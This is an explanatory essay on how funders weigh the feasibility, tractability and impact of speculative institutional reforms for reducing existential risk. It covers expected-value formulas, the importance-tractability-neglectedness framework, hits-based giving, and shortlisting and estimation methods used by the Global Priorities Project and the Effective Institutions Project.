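# Choosing between speculative institutional strategies for reducing existential risk: feasibility against potential impact

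## The problem of choosing between institutional strategies

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence and a permanent global totalitarian state. The definition in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) also covers disasters that leave some people alive but unable to rebuild society.

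Institutions are the "rules of the game" of social life, a phrase that *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) takes from the economist Douglass North. They include formal institutions, such as laws and public policies, and informal ones, such as norms and conventions. An institutional strategy is a plan to lower existential risk by creating or changing laws, public bodies, treaties or the rules that govern them.

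Such plans are attractive mostly because of their scale. The United States federal government spent about $6 trillion in its 2022 budget, far more than any philanthropic budget, and it can also legislate. Institutions also tend to persist. Barrett and Schmidt observe, for example, that the US Constitution still constrains American decisions. And governments, unlike private donors, can make free riders contribute. A country that lowers existential risk bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others unless an agreement binds them all.

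But anything that large is hard to change. A foundation with a few million dollars, or a researcher with a few years to give, can seriously pursue only a handful of reforms, and has to choose them with very little evidence about which would pass or what effects they would have.

A strategy is speculative when nobody has tried anything like it, or when nobody can measure its effect on existential risk. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2021 chapter by John and MacAskill on making governments look further ahead, proposes a permanent citizens' assembly to represent future generations, which no government has ever set up. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations, but the Global Priorities Project found little evidence on whether such offices work. It expected more evidence to be hard to gather, since few countries have tried them and those few are unlike the rest. Effects on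 existential risk are even harder to measure, because humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe. A charity that hands out malaria nets can count deaths before and after, but no statistic would show that an institution had halved the risk of an existential catastrophe.

### The range of proposals

John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019) collects 33 designs that he describes as ranging from incremental to relatively utopian. The proposals below come from several sources, cover a similar range, and extend it to international law.

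- A research unit inside government publishes reports on long-term trends and on dangers that fall outside the election cycle. Singapore has one, and the United States had one from 1972 to 1995.
- A posterity impact statement obliges legislators to publish an estimate of what a bill would do to people decades from now.
- A commissioner or parliamentary committee for future generations reviews the work of other departments. Wales has the first and Finland the second.
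- A futures assembly brings together 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, to give the government non-binding advice on behalf of future people.
- A legislative chamber for future generations would sit above the ordinary lower house, and no bill could become law without passing both.
- An international pandemic exercise has health and security officials from many states rehearse their response to a pathogen designed to defeat the usual countermeasures.
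- A UN office for existential risk would coordinate agencies whose mandates each cover a part of the problem.
- An amendment to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, would make it a crime to expose humanity recklessly to extinction.
- A verified global treaty on a dangerous technology would commit states to restrict or renounce it, and to admit inspectors who check that they have.

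The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is the nearest thing to a success at the far end of this list. It came into force in 1989, and nearly all states have ratified it. It had no central enforcement body. But the Global Priorities Project warned that many existential risks may be much harder to resolve.

### Feasibility, tractability and impact

John planned to rate each of his 33 designs on how much long-run good it would do and, separately, on whether it was politically feasible. A funder needs to keep these two ratings separate and also needs a third quantity.

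Feasibility is the chance that a proposal is adopted and lasts, given a serious attempt. People often forget the second condition. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill infer from these two cases that offices with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. After a commenter pointed out a non-political obstacle, that some reforms are easy to get wrong in the details, John agreed to widen his criterion to "overall implementability".

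Impact is how far existential risk falls if the proposal is adopted and works. It can be close to zero even for a quite feasible proposal, such as a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about human extinction. The Global Priorities Project favoured building this kind of attention, but thought the resolution unlikely to have a noticeable direct effect because most states would go on reducing risk exactly as much as they had already intended. Judged on that direct effect alone, the resolution is a low-leverage option, meaning a proposal whose full success would barely lower existential risk. Its supporters would reply that it gives later negotiators something to cite. The chamber for future generations has greater potential impact but is less feasible. It would hold a veto over all national legislation, and its proposers say it would need a long-term culture stronger than that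 of any modern nation.

A strategy is tractable to the extent that extra money or effort raises its chance of adoption. People often use the word as a synonym for feasibility, which leads to mistakes. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, all four of the international commissions that examined the response recommended a new emergency centre at the World Health Organization. A reform with that much backing may be very feasible, but it was probably not tractable for a small foundation thinking of paying for a fifth report, because the report would have changed little. The relevant measure for the foundation is its counterfactual contribution, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

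An infeasible strategy can also be mistaken for one that funding cannot help. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of a treaty from 1% to 3%. The treaty would still be infeasible because it would almost certainly fail, but funding the campaign would triple the chance of getting it.

### What a grant is worth

These quantities fit into one formula:

> value of a grant = rise in the chance of adoption that the grant causes × fall in existential risk if adopted × value of avoiding the catastrophe

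Tractability determines the first factor, and impact determines the second. Feasibility counts only in the first factor, as the difference between the chance of adoption with the grant and the chance without it.

A short calculation shows why the rise in the chance of adoption and the fall in risk are multiplied rather than added. Let *p* be the chance of adoption without the grant and *q* the chance with it. Let *R* be the probability of catastrophe if the reform fails and *S* the lower probability if it passes. Without the grant, the overall probability of catastrophe is *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *R*, or *R* − *p* × (*R* − *S*). With the grant, it is *R* − *q* × (*R* − *S*). The grant therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by (*q* − *p*) × (*R* − *S*), which is the rise in the chance of adoption times the fall in risk. Multiplying this by the value of avoiding the catastrophe gives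 the gain in expected value, where expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.

The grant does good only if it changes the decision, and then only to the extent that the new institution lowers the risk. If either factor is zero, so is the benefit. Averaging scores out of ten obscures this, because a reform that scores ten for feasibility and zero for impact still gets a five, even though it would do nothing to reduce the risk.

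Two grants with invented numbers illustrate the formula. Grant A raises the chance that a country creates a research unit from 40% to 60%, and the unit would cut existential risk by one in a million. The product is 0.2 × 0.000001, or one in five million. Grant B, of the same size, funds a campaign that raises the chance of a technology treaty from 1% to 1.1%, and the treaty would cut the risk by one in a thousand. That product is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is five times as large. But if the campaign raised the chance of a treaty only from 1% to 1.01%, Grant A would be twice as good as Grant B. The ranking therefore depends on whether the campaign adds a tenth or a hundredth of a percentage point, and nobody can tell which by looking at the campaign.

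The fall in risk has to be an average over the ways an adopted reform might turn out. If a new UN office has a one-in-ten chance of working, and would cut the risk by one in a thousand if it did, the figure to enter is one in ten thousand. When both grants address the same catastrophe, the value of avoiding it is the same for each, so it drops out of the comparison. It matters when the money could instead go to something unrelated, such as malaria nets. It can then outweigh every other factor, because on many views of the future it is so large that even a tiny reduction in risk comes out ahead.

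### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders seldom start from a single reform. They usually start a step further back, with the choice of which problem to work on, and the standard tool for that choice is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grant-making project that became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a form in which the three terms multiply:

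> importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
>
> tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources
>
> neglectedness = proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollar

"Share of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "Proportional rise in resources" cancels between the second and the third. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which the funder wanted to know but could not estimate directly.

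Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on some danger, so that an extra $100,000 is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, and solving the whole problem would cut existential risk by one in a thousand, the $100,000 reduces existential risk by one in a million. If the world were already spending $1 billion, the same amount would be a 0.01% increase and would reduce the risk by a hundredth as much. This is the only reason the framework includes neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which sets out the version used by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives mass immunisation of children as an example of a superb programme that is a doubtful choice for a new donor, because governments and large foundations already pursue it. But a neglected problem isn't necessarily a good choice either. Ageing is an enormous problem,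 but it is neglected partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

Tractability here is broader than the tractability of a single reform. It is the share of a problem that more money would solve, which depends both on how much the money raises the chance of adoption and on what adoption would achieve. The formula for a grant keeps these two factors separate. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. The expected values are equal, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell a safe small reform from a large one that is unlikely to succeed.

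The identity holds for any numbers because its terms cancel, so its truth is no evidence that the numbers are accurate. The calculation also fails for a proposal on which nobody has yet spent anything, because the first dollar is an infinite proportional increase. The framework suits problems with diminishing returns, where early money takes the best opportunities. Returns may not diminish in a campaign for a treaty or a constitutional change, since support that falls one vote short can achieve nothing and one more vote can secure the whole change. MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed a variant that can handle constant or rising returns. It replaces neglectedness with a more general factor for how existing work on a problem changes the value of further work. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so a motivated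 person can raise a favoured problem's rank by redefining its scope. Proposals that differ as much in breadth as "create an office for future generations in Wales" and "improve global governance" should not be ranked in the same table.

### Four views on how to choose

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the algebra. They disagree about what to do when every number in it is a guess.

Supporters of long shots practise hits-based giving, funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Others would gather proposals widely, score them and study only the best, as the Global Priorities Project did when it cut 107 ideas to three. Advocates of modest, tested reforms would start with changes that can pass now and survive the next election, then build up to stronger ones. Supporters of ambitious international measures answer that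 the worst dangers cross borders, and that a treaty that is unlikely to succeed may still be worth more than any number of national offices that leave those dangers in place.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate the chance of a political change well enough to use the figure, and how far to trust a calculation that multiplies a tiny, poorly supported probability by an enormous stake. Some of it is about bias, since a funder who rejects everything that looks intractable may be left with proposals that would barely matter even if they all succeeded. The expected value can also be negative, because an institution can raise existential risk as well as lower it, and then someone has to decide who may take that chance on everyone's behalf. A funder who cannot settle these questions must still choose whether to commit the money now, pay for a small trial first, or divide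 the money among strategies that rest on different guesses.

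## The case for backing long shots

Hits-based giving follows from taking expected value literally. *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of this view by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the funder regards them as equally promising. If the risky grant had an 11% chance of success, it would be the better choice, even though it would still fail 89% of the time.

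A funder needs to make many such grants before a success is likely. If a foundation makes ten independent grants with a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. With fifty grants, that chance drops below 1%. But some institutional strategies are much longer shots, and a funder that backed a hundred independent campaigns with a 1% chance each would still have a 37% chance of getting nothing. This doesn't lower the expected value, but a wise funder and a foolish one could both go decades without a success.

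The view was more cautious at first. Karnofsky (2012), in *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record*, argued that a project's likelihood of success is much easier to judge than its upside, or potential for huge impact. His example was Union Square Ventures, an investment firm that liked Airbnb's team and product but declined to invest because it wasn't sure how big the company would get. He therefore opposed relying heavily on estimates of potential impact, though he would still consider a project with no track record if it had strong people and a plan to learn from real-world feedback.

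By 2016 his view had shifted somewhat. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, he was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail", and he used the best plausible outcome as a rough measure of a project's importance. The two approaches favor different institutional reforms. A futures assembly can start with a single trial session and improve from there, which suits the 2012 approach. A treaty campaign offers fewer lessons along the way, so it appeals mainly to a funder willing to estimate the upside.

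### Four reasons to expect hits

Coefficient Giving's first argument is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research that sparked the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment shunned it, and the March of Dimes backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientific scepticism. One success of that size could make up for many failures. The example closest to an institutional strategy appears only in Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which cites Steve Teles's history of the American conservative legal movement. The movement's donors funded long-term goals without being able to predict success and, in Teles's account, profoundly changed how the legal profession operates. Karnofsky noted that he chose his examples for the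 size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good.

Philanthropists also answer to fewer people. Governments have to justify their spending to voters and companies have to satisfy shareholders, while a foundation can back an unpopular idea or wait decades for results. This freedom suits work on existential risk fairly well, because many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote.

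Venture capital is a working model for backing long shots, since a few enormous successes produce most of an investor's returns. The comparison is weaker for institutional reform because an investor eventually finds out what a company is worth, while a funder who helps set up a UN office for existential risk will never have a market price to judge it by.

The remaining argument is that long shots are more likely to be neglected. If an idea has strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal, somebody has probably funded it already. Founders Pledge's *One year of the Catalytic Impact Fund* reports that the ready-made applications the fund received clustered around the safest and most measurable ideas, and that other funders were seeing the same ones. But Karnofsky warned that funders with only a superficial understanding of a field risk favouring projects that others have rejected for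 good reasons.

### Telling a good long shot from a bad one

A funder who doesn't insist on strong evidence, expert consensus or a high chance of success needs some other way to turn projects down. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky dropped all three requirements. He also accepted controversy, reasons too complex to explain fully in writing, and advice from friends, as long as staff disclosed the connection to decision-makers. He admitted that a funder working this way will often look overconfident and underinformed, and may be both.

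The two statements between them put forward these safeguards:

- The problem should be important and neglected, with a tractable way to make progress on it.
- The grantee should have clear goals. If Coefficient Giving isn't sure what success would look like, it doesn't fund the project.
- The people should have a strong record, even if their approach is unproven.
- Someone with deep knowledge of the field should be excited about the grant. It needs no consensus, though Karnofsky would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed.
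- Even partial success should be very valuable, and the worst plausible outcome should be acceptable.
- Staff should write down the odds they give a project and check them later.

Some institutional proposals do better on these tests than others. An international pandemic exercise has a clear goal, and officials could learn something useful even if it went badly. A UN resolution on human extinction also has a clear goal, but it would achieve little even in the best case. A legislative chamber for future generations could achieve a lot, but nobody has a track record of creating one.

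The safeguards leave a lot to the judgement of whoever knows the field best. An outsider can check whether that person has clear goals and an experienced grantee, but not easily whether the estimated odds are accurate. The funder has the same difficulty, and may hear about the field mostly from people who already share its views.

### Zoning reform and pandemic preparedness

Coefficient Giving supports its approach with several cases, including two campaigns for political change. In parts of the United States, local laws prohibit dense new housing. GiveWell's *Land Use Reform*, an early investigation, explained that this raises prices and pushes people away from well-paid work. Earlier reform efforts had repeatedly failed against well-organised homeowners, and many progressives feared that looser rules would displace poorer residents. Coefficient Giving nonetheless became the first major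 backer of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns to allow more building.

When Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for a new statewide group, California YIMBY, it called the grant "unusually risky". It also estimated that each new home in coastal California had a social value in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and cited broad agreement that the state needed millions more homes. If, for example, a million homes were worth $200,000 each, or $200 billion in total, the grant would cover its cost by raising the chance of building them by one in 400,000. Almost any campaign with a stake this large would pass the same test, so a funder has to choose between campaigns on other grounds.

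Open Philanthropy had some early results to judge by in this case. It had already funded the group's founders, who had sponsored a successful 2017 bill to strengthen California's Housing Accountability Act. In April 2019 it gave the group $2 million over two years. By August 2022 its grants for land-use reform had passed $12 million, according to *Land use reform*, an EA Forum entry. New York City adopted its largest zoning reform in 60 years in 2024, and California passed a major housing law, SB 79, in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) predicts that such reforms will enable hundreds of thousands of new homes.

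These are real political victories, and the funder increased its support as the movement proved itself, much as Karnofsky had recommended in 2012. But Coefficient Giving doesn't estimate how likely the laws were to pass without its grants, and most of the homes haven't been built yet. Housing campaigners could also lose in one city or state and still try many others, while people seeking a global treaty have far fewer chances to practise.

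Better pandemic preparedness looked easier to achieve after COVID-19. The Biden administration announced a $65 billion plan for vaccines, early-warning systems and stockpiles over seven to ten years. BioEdge's *Biden Administration to launch an ‘Apollo mission’ to defeat future pandemics* quoted the White House science adviser's warning that a worse pandemic could come within a decade. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team supported advocacy for stronger preparedness, and the campaign had early momentum, but the funder reports that most of the proposed funding was never authorised. It treats such failures as part of pursuing large gains and has continued to pay for similar work. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support* (2024) records a further $4.6 million over two years for work on US biodefence policy.

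So a reform with a long history of defeats made progress, while one with a recent catastrophe and a White House plan behind it mostly failed. That is some reason to distrust first impressions of feasibility, but one result can't settle how often long shots succeed. Suppose a funder thinks its campaigns are equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of success each. One failure lowers the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 48%, and ten failures lower it to 28%. A single success raises it to 91%, but only if the funder counts the failures as well.

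### Counting hits against all grants

The historical examples lack such a count. Karnofsky conceded that survivorship bias was possible, since he had chosen successes and did not know how many similar projects had failed. But he argued that each philanthropist in his examples would have been on a fairly short list of prominent donors interested in the same issue. That limits the number of rival donors on each issue, but not the number of issues or the number of failed grants each donor made.

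Even cases selected as successes can be hard to assess. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* found many foundations that had persuaded universities to change what they taught, but in most of those cases the long-term impact remained unclear.

Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, worried that hits-based giving with poor selection would amount to giving at random. He proposed adding up the good done by the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations of 1975 to 2000, then dividing it by the foundations' total spending. He would be pretty convinced by hits-based giving if the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people.

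In March 2017 Wildeford and a colleague changed the design to a comparison of 40 grants. Half would come from funders that took big risks and half from funders that preferred proven programmes, and the two judges would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. The study never happened in that form. By August he had found that most foundations had no public digital grant records, and those that existed typically started after 2000.

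Morgan Davis, writing for Open Philanthropy, explained that the funder had first expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant. It changed course as the first grants ended because it had decided that hits-based giving limits the benefits of focusing on grantees' accountability. GiveWell reviewed a past grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found that the campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about 25%, which made the grant about as cost-effective as originally estimated. An advocacy grant rarely allows such a direct check, but a funder can still record whether the proposed law passed.

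One review covered a whole class of Open Philanthropy's grants, including criminal justice, immigration, land use, macroeconomic policy and scientific research. *GiveWell's top charities are increasingly hard to beat* reports that the grants had produced fewer hits than expected that were as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, whose estimated cost-effectiveness had risen. This is evidence against the idea that a careful funder will reliably find hits. But the review may have come too early to judge slow reforms, since the big housing laws in New York and California passed only in 2024 and 2025.

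Better data exist on how well staff can predict what a grantee will do. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 forecasts about Open Philanthropy's grants. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false, and 382 of those came true. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events to which staff gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. The exception was forecasts above 90%, of which only slightly more than half came true, but there were only eight of these. Staff typically scored their own forecasts, and many of the forecasts were about milestones such as hiring people or opening an office. A grantee can meet all its milestones without changing a law, so the share of forecasts that came true (51%) does not measure how often grants have a large impact.

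In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) followed up complete grant rounds, covering 23 mostly speculative grants worth about $804,000. Six had gone better than expected, five as expected and six worse. He found very little information on the other six, which had received 36% of the money. He relied mainly on brief web searches, and his ratings compare each grant with expectations and don't measure how much good it did. For example, he rated a $39,000 grant for videos about AI alignment as better than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, but it was still uncertain whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. He also found that people with experience of the work they had applied to do seemed to perform significantly better, which supports the advice to look for a strong record.

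Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports on 73 grants from two rounds of the blog's grant programme, which cost about $3 million in total. The start-ups it funded were worth very roughly $50 million, and much of that came from one company, as one would expect from the comparison with venture capital. The author had no similar measure for the charitable grants, but thought lobbying and advocacy groups looked most impressive. One of them, Good Ancestors, got the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. The author thought its achievements went a substantial way towards repaying the cost of the whole programme.

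The author was also wary of this result. Lobbyists may simply be good at sounding successful, and politicians may make people feel heard without changing policy. A grant can be hard to judge even when it leads to a vote. In Seattle, grantees proposed approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system on the same ballot, the rival narrowly passed, and the author couldn't say whether the grant had succeeded. Grants to people with conventional credentials also usually did better than grants to small start-ups, which counts somewhat against the claim that the best opportunities tend to look strange.

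Neither follow-up gives a hit rate that a funder could apply to institutional strategies. A longer record of campaigns might show how often grants like these lead to a new law or treaty. Even then, as Wildeford accepted, the value of reducing existential risk may never be known.

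## The case for scoring and shortlisting proposals

A funder who cannot tell how often political long shots succeed can still compare proposals before funding any. Supporters of shortlisting would gather ideas from many people, score them on the same criteria and cut the list in stages, so that only the most promising get a detailed study. A shortlist can include ideas that nobody is championing, whereas a hits-based funder usually starts with a project that some expert is already excited about.

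One reason to search widely is that a funder's first ideas depend partly on whom it knows. The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve powerful organisations' decisions, hoped that a structured method would lead it to institutions it had not thought of and reduce its bias towards familiar ones. It also argued that people who avoid rough estimates will probably rely on even vaguer intuitions instead.

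Cutting the list in stages saves work. If a detailed study takes two weeks, studying 107 proposals takes about four years, while studying 17 takes eight months. But a good proposal can be cut before anyone studies it in detail. If the best proposal has an 80% chance of surviving each cut, it has only a 51% chance of surviving three. Losing it is tolerable if several others are nearly as good, but serious if it is worth far more than the rest.

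### Cutting 107 ideas to three

The Global Priorities Project collected its 107 ideas from its own brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford in February 2016 and a joint session of two university institutes that June. It asked participants to be creative rather than reliable. It sorted the ideas to spot gaps, grouping them by whether they would prevent a catastrophe, improve the response to it, help people endure it or help survivors rebuild.

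The team removed duplicates, ideas too vague to act on, ideas that only one particular actor could carry out and ideas that did not concern the international community. Each member then scored the rest independently, in random order, on three things:

- how difficult the idea would be to implement
- how much value it would create if implemented
- how many resources were already going towards it

The scoring criteria are roughly feasibility, impact and neglectedness. Scoring independently keeps one confident colleague from swaying the others, and scoring in a random order keeps the same proposals from always coming last, when everyone is tired.

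The 15 ideas with the highest combined scores went forward. The team added two that had narrowly missed the cut, because their categories would otherwise have disappeared from the shortlist. Overriding the scores was probably sensible. If a team underrates recovery measures in general, for example, a strict cut-off could remove the whole category because of that one mistake.

The team then examined how each of the 17 would work, how large its effect might be, how long it would take and who was doing something similar. It gave short reasons for the ideas it dropped:

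- International agreements on emergency stockpiles might not ensure fair distribution in a global catastrophe, and it was unclear whether large stockpiles were cost-effective.
- A prize for cheap technology to detect new viruses would add little, because the field already had enough funding.
- Compulsory liability insurance for risky pathogen research was plausible, but it was a matter for synthetic biologists, and a recent review of such research had already closed.
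- Exercises in which one team looks for weaknesses in an institution and another tries to fix them would be hard to run responsibly, because they would involve classified information.
- A forecasting body for existential risk was probably worse than a general existential risk organisation, which could decide for itself how much to spend on forecasting.

Most of these ideas failed because they were awkward to carry out or overlapped with other work, not because they would have achieved little. This matters to critics who suspect that scoring favours easy reforms. Some of the reasons were temporary, so a funder could reasonably return to liability insurance, for example, when the next review of pathogen research opens.

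Six ideas reached the last stage, where the team consulted specialists. It dropped a proposal for a large increase in research funding after feedback from a workshop. It also dropped a proposed agreement between scientific publishers to withhold dangerous findings, partly because export controls might already cover the international part. The team reduced a new World Bank fund for pandemic emergencies to a side note. The fund had $500 million in insurance and up to $100 million in cash, which looked small compared with the $7 billion spent on Ebola response and recovery.

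The first of the three winners was governance of research into solar radiation management, or cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Good rules could let scientists study a technology that might limit extreme warming, and could make it easier to write rules for using it later. Research funding was only about $11 million in 2013, so the field was not crowded. But the team thought that even discussing the technology might weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that badly designed rules could block useful research.

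International exercises for engineered pandemics were also shortlisted. The team thought a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a scenario, was achievable, and exercises have influenced policy before. In 2002 the US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had exposed how poorly prepared it was. However, countries might have to reveal what biological defences they have, so thorough planning may be possible only among close allies.

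The last winning proposal was to build international attention to existential risk. The team admitted that every measure it suggested for this could succeed and still produce no tangible result. It recommended the work anyway because it could just as easily imagine attention playing a decisive part, for instance by persuading one senior official to make existential risk a personal mission. It also warned that publicity is very hard to undo.

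Two of these winners had changed a good deal during the process. The geoengineering proposal began as a treaty committing states to decisive action in the event of extreme climate change. The attention-building proposal absorbed at least four ideas, including training for diplomats and a UN centre for existential risk. The first-round scores are therefore a poor guide to the value of these two recommendations. The team mainly used the scores to decide which ideas to spend time improving.

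The Global Priorities Project acknowledged limits to its method. It thought that a group with a different perspective would very likely have produced a different set of ideas, and that excellent proposals might be missing. It also suspected that a proper assessment might need one person with expertise in both existential risk and the relevant field. It had not studied the rejected ideas closely enough to say definitively whether they were good or bad.

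### What to score

When John collected his 33 designs, he planned to review the promising ones more thoroughly than the rest. Besides long-run effect and political feasibility, *Institutions for Future Generations* has two criteria that the Global Priorities Project did not score. One is the risk that other interests, especially short-term ones, will capture the institution. A political party might try to control a body that votes on behalf of future people. The other is how well the design would serve as a symbol for a wider movement concerned with the long term.

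John published the list before finishing the scores and asked for criticism, which had some of the benefits of a workshop. Sam Hilton, who was working on similar reforms in the UK, replied with more than 25 further ideas, such as having the national audit office oversee long-term policy. John had already seen these, and had left many out because they were too general or too small. Another commenter proposed giving every citizen a security that would pay out in 100 years, with the amount depending on how highly people then rated the century's decisions. Others soon pointed out that an owner could sell just before doing something harmful, and that people who held the security in 2119 would have a reason to give high ratings whatever had happened.

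Hilton would also have changed the criteria. He would have kept long-run effect but added strength of evidence. Policies that already work in many places would get the top grade, those with laboratory or academic evidence a middle grade, and ideas with no evidence yet the lowest. He would also have dropped symbolic value. UK campaigners were then promoting a Future Generations Bill that combined about ten proposals, so any symbolic value belonged to the package rather than to any single reform.

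John accepted the point about evidence, which Max Stauffer had also made to him. Hilton's comment also led John to widen his feasibility criterion to implementability. John was not fully convinced that he should ignore symbolism, but he agreed that even a dull reform could become a symbol if presented the right way.

Age-weighted voting, one of the 33 designs, shows why scoring should take evidence into account. It would give younger people's votes more weight, on the assumption that they care more about the future. A high score for long-run effect would have rested on that assumption, which nobody had established. Commenters cited a nationally representative survey that did not find support for the idea that younger people see future people as equally deserving of help, though it did find that older people gave more priority to people alive today. Other psychological research suggested the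 opposite, that older people discount the future less.

John finished the research in 2020 but never polished it. He released his working document in 2023, by which time he had become less optimistic about designing new institutions. He did not guarantee that the scores were accurate, consistent or informative. He had meant to develop a better scoring system and advised readers to treat the existing one as notes to himself. The 33 designs are still a useful catalogue, but the scores are not a sound basis for choosing between them.

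### Estimating the value of a single strategy

The Effective Institutions Project replaced scores with estimates in real units, such as dollars or percentage points of existential risk. It uses "institution" to mean a formal organisation, such as a government agency or a company. Its framework has two models.

The specific-strategy model is for someone with a concrete plan to change a particular organisation. They estimate how much good the change would do, how long it would last and how much their involvement would raise its chance of success. They then subtract the expected harm and compare the result with the cost. The calculation is close to the formula for the value of a grant, with durability and harm added.

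A ballot initiative in Zürich shows how it works. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, launched the initiative in 2016 to increase the city's foreign aid and direct it towards cost-effective programmes. A modified version passed in 2019 with 70% of the vote and roughly doubled the aid budget, to about $8 million a year. The Effective Institutions Project measured the benefit in wellbeing-adjusted life years, which count both longer and happier lives, and used these inputs:

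- The new law would produce between 700 and 25,000 wellbeing-adjusted life years annually.
- It would last 25 to 80 years. The previous law had stood for nearly 50.
- The foundation had estimated a 9% chance of success while raising money. Without the foundation, the chance was roughly zero.
- Failure might have discouraged similar campaigns in other Swiss cities, at a cost of up to 80 wellbeing-adjusted life years.
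- The campaign cost about $220,000, more than twice the original forecast.

The campaign had a 9% chance of success and an estimated benefit of 40 to 10,000 wellbeing-adjusted life years for every $100,000 spent, with a median of 1,600. That median is higher than the 400 for cash transfers to poor people but lower than the 4,000 for malaria prevention, both of which are proven programmes.

It was right to use 9% even though the initiative passed, because the aim was to judge the decision to fund it. But Zürich was an unusually easy case, because the amount of money was known and researchers had already measured what similar aid achieves. A funder estimating the effect of a UN office on human extinction would have neither advantage.

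### Ranking institutions before choosing a reform

The generic-strategy model is for someone who doesn't yet have a plan and wants to know which institutions are worth investigating. The user estimates how much existential risk an institution could influence, how much better its decisions could become, and how much of that improvement other reformers would achieve anyway.

The Effective Institutions Project tried this on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and vaccines. It took published estimates of the existential risk from pandemics over the next century, which ran from 0.0002% to 3%, and guessed that the FDA could influence between 0.1% and 5% of that risk. The top of both ranges gives 5% of 3%, or 0.15 percentage points. Adding food crises and all other risks brought the maximum to about 0.17 points. The project guessed that reform could remove 60% of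 this, and that half of that improvement would happen without the funder's help. That left a maximum benefit of about 0.05 percentage points.

The lower ends of the same ranges give a benefit more than 10,000 times smaller. The project estimated that the true figure was probably between 0.0001 and 0.001 percentage points, but this does not quite fit its own inputs. It had called a 1-in-10,000 chance that the FDA would determine humanity's future "more plausible" than the maximum. Taking 60% of that and halving it gives 0.003 percentage points, three times the top of the stated range. An error of that size hardly changes the conclusion when the inputs are this uncertain, but it shows how easy it is to make mistakes with very small percentages.

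The generic model also leaves out accidental harm, because that depends on the design of a reform nobody has chosen yet. The project therefore treats the model's result as an upper bound. It suggests using the generic model to find promising institutions and the specific model to look for good strategies within them.

In a later landscape analysis, the Effective Institutions Project applied the generic model more widely. It compiled 1,207 institutions from existing lists of employers, universities, foundations and companies, and added government agencies and political parties. It also identified the organisations that appeared most often among the members of 55 global commissions, and sought nominations from 92 experts, 30 of whom replied. It then chose 77 institutions for further research and completed profiles of 41.

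Seven institutions ranked in the top ten for both wellbeing over the next ten years and existential risk over the next hundred. Four were technology companies (Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind), two were parts of the US government (the National Security Council and the President's Executive Office), and one was the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. The other three in the top ten for existential risk were Alphabet, the European Union and the US Congress.

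The project claimed that spending $100 million a year could eliminate as much as a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. It isn't clear how long the spending would have to continue, but the model assumes a one-off commitment of $100 million to each institution, perhaps spread over several years. Ten institutions would therefore cost $1 billion, or $100 million a year for a decade.

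The claimed benefit follows from three other figures. The project put total existential risk over the century at about 8%. It estimated that reforming all 41 institutions could remove up to 1.2 percentage points of this, and that the top ten accounted for over 70% of the opportunity. Seventy per cent of 1.2 is 0.84 points, about a tenth of 8%. If the spending had to continue for the whole century, the programme would cost $10 billion and be a tenth as cost-effective.

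These figures imply that each $1 million lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by about one in 120,000, but the project asked readers not to take them literally. The $100 million would fund a large programme that was assumed to be well designed, although nobody had designed it, and the model was mainly a way to compare institutions with one another.

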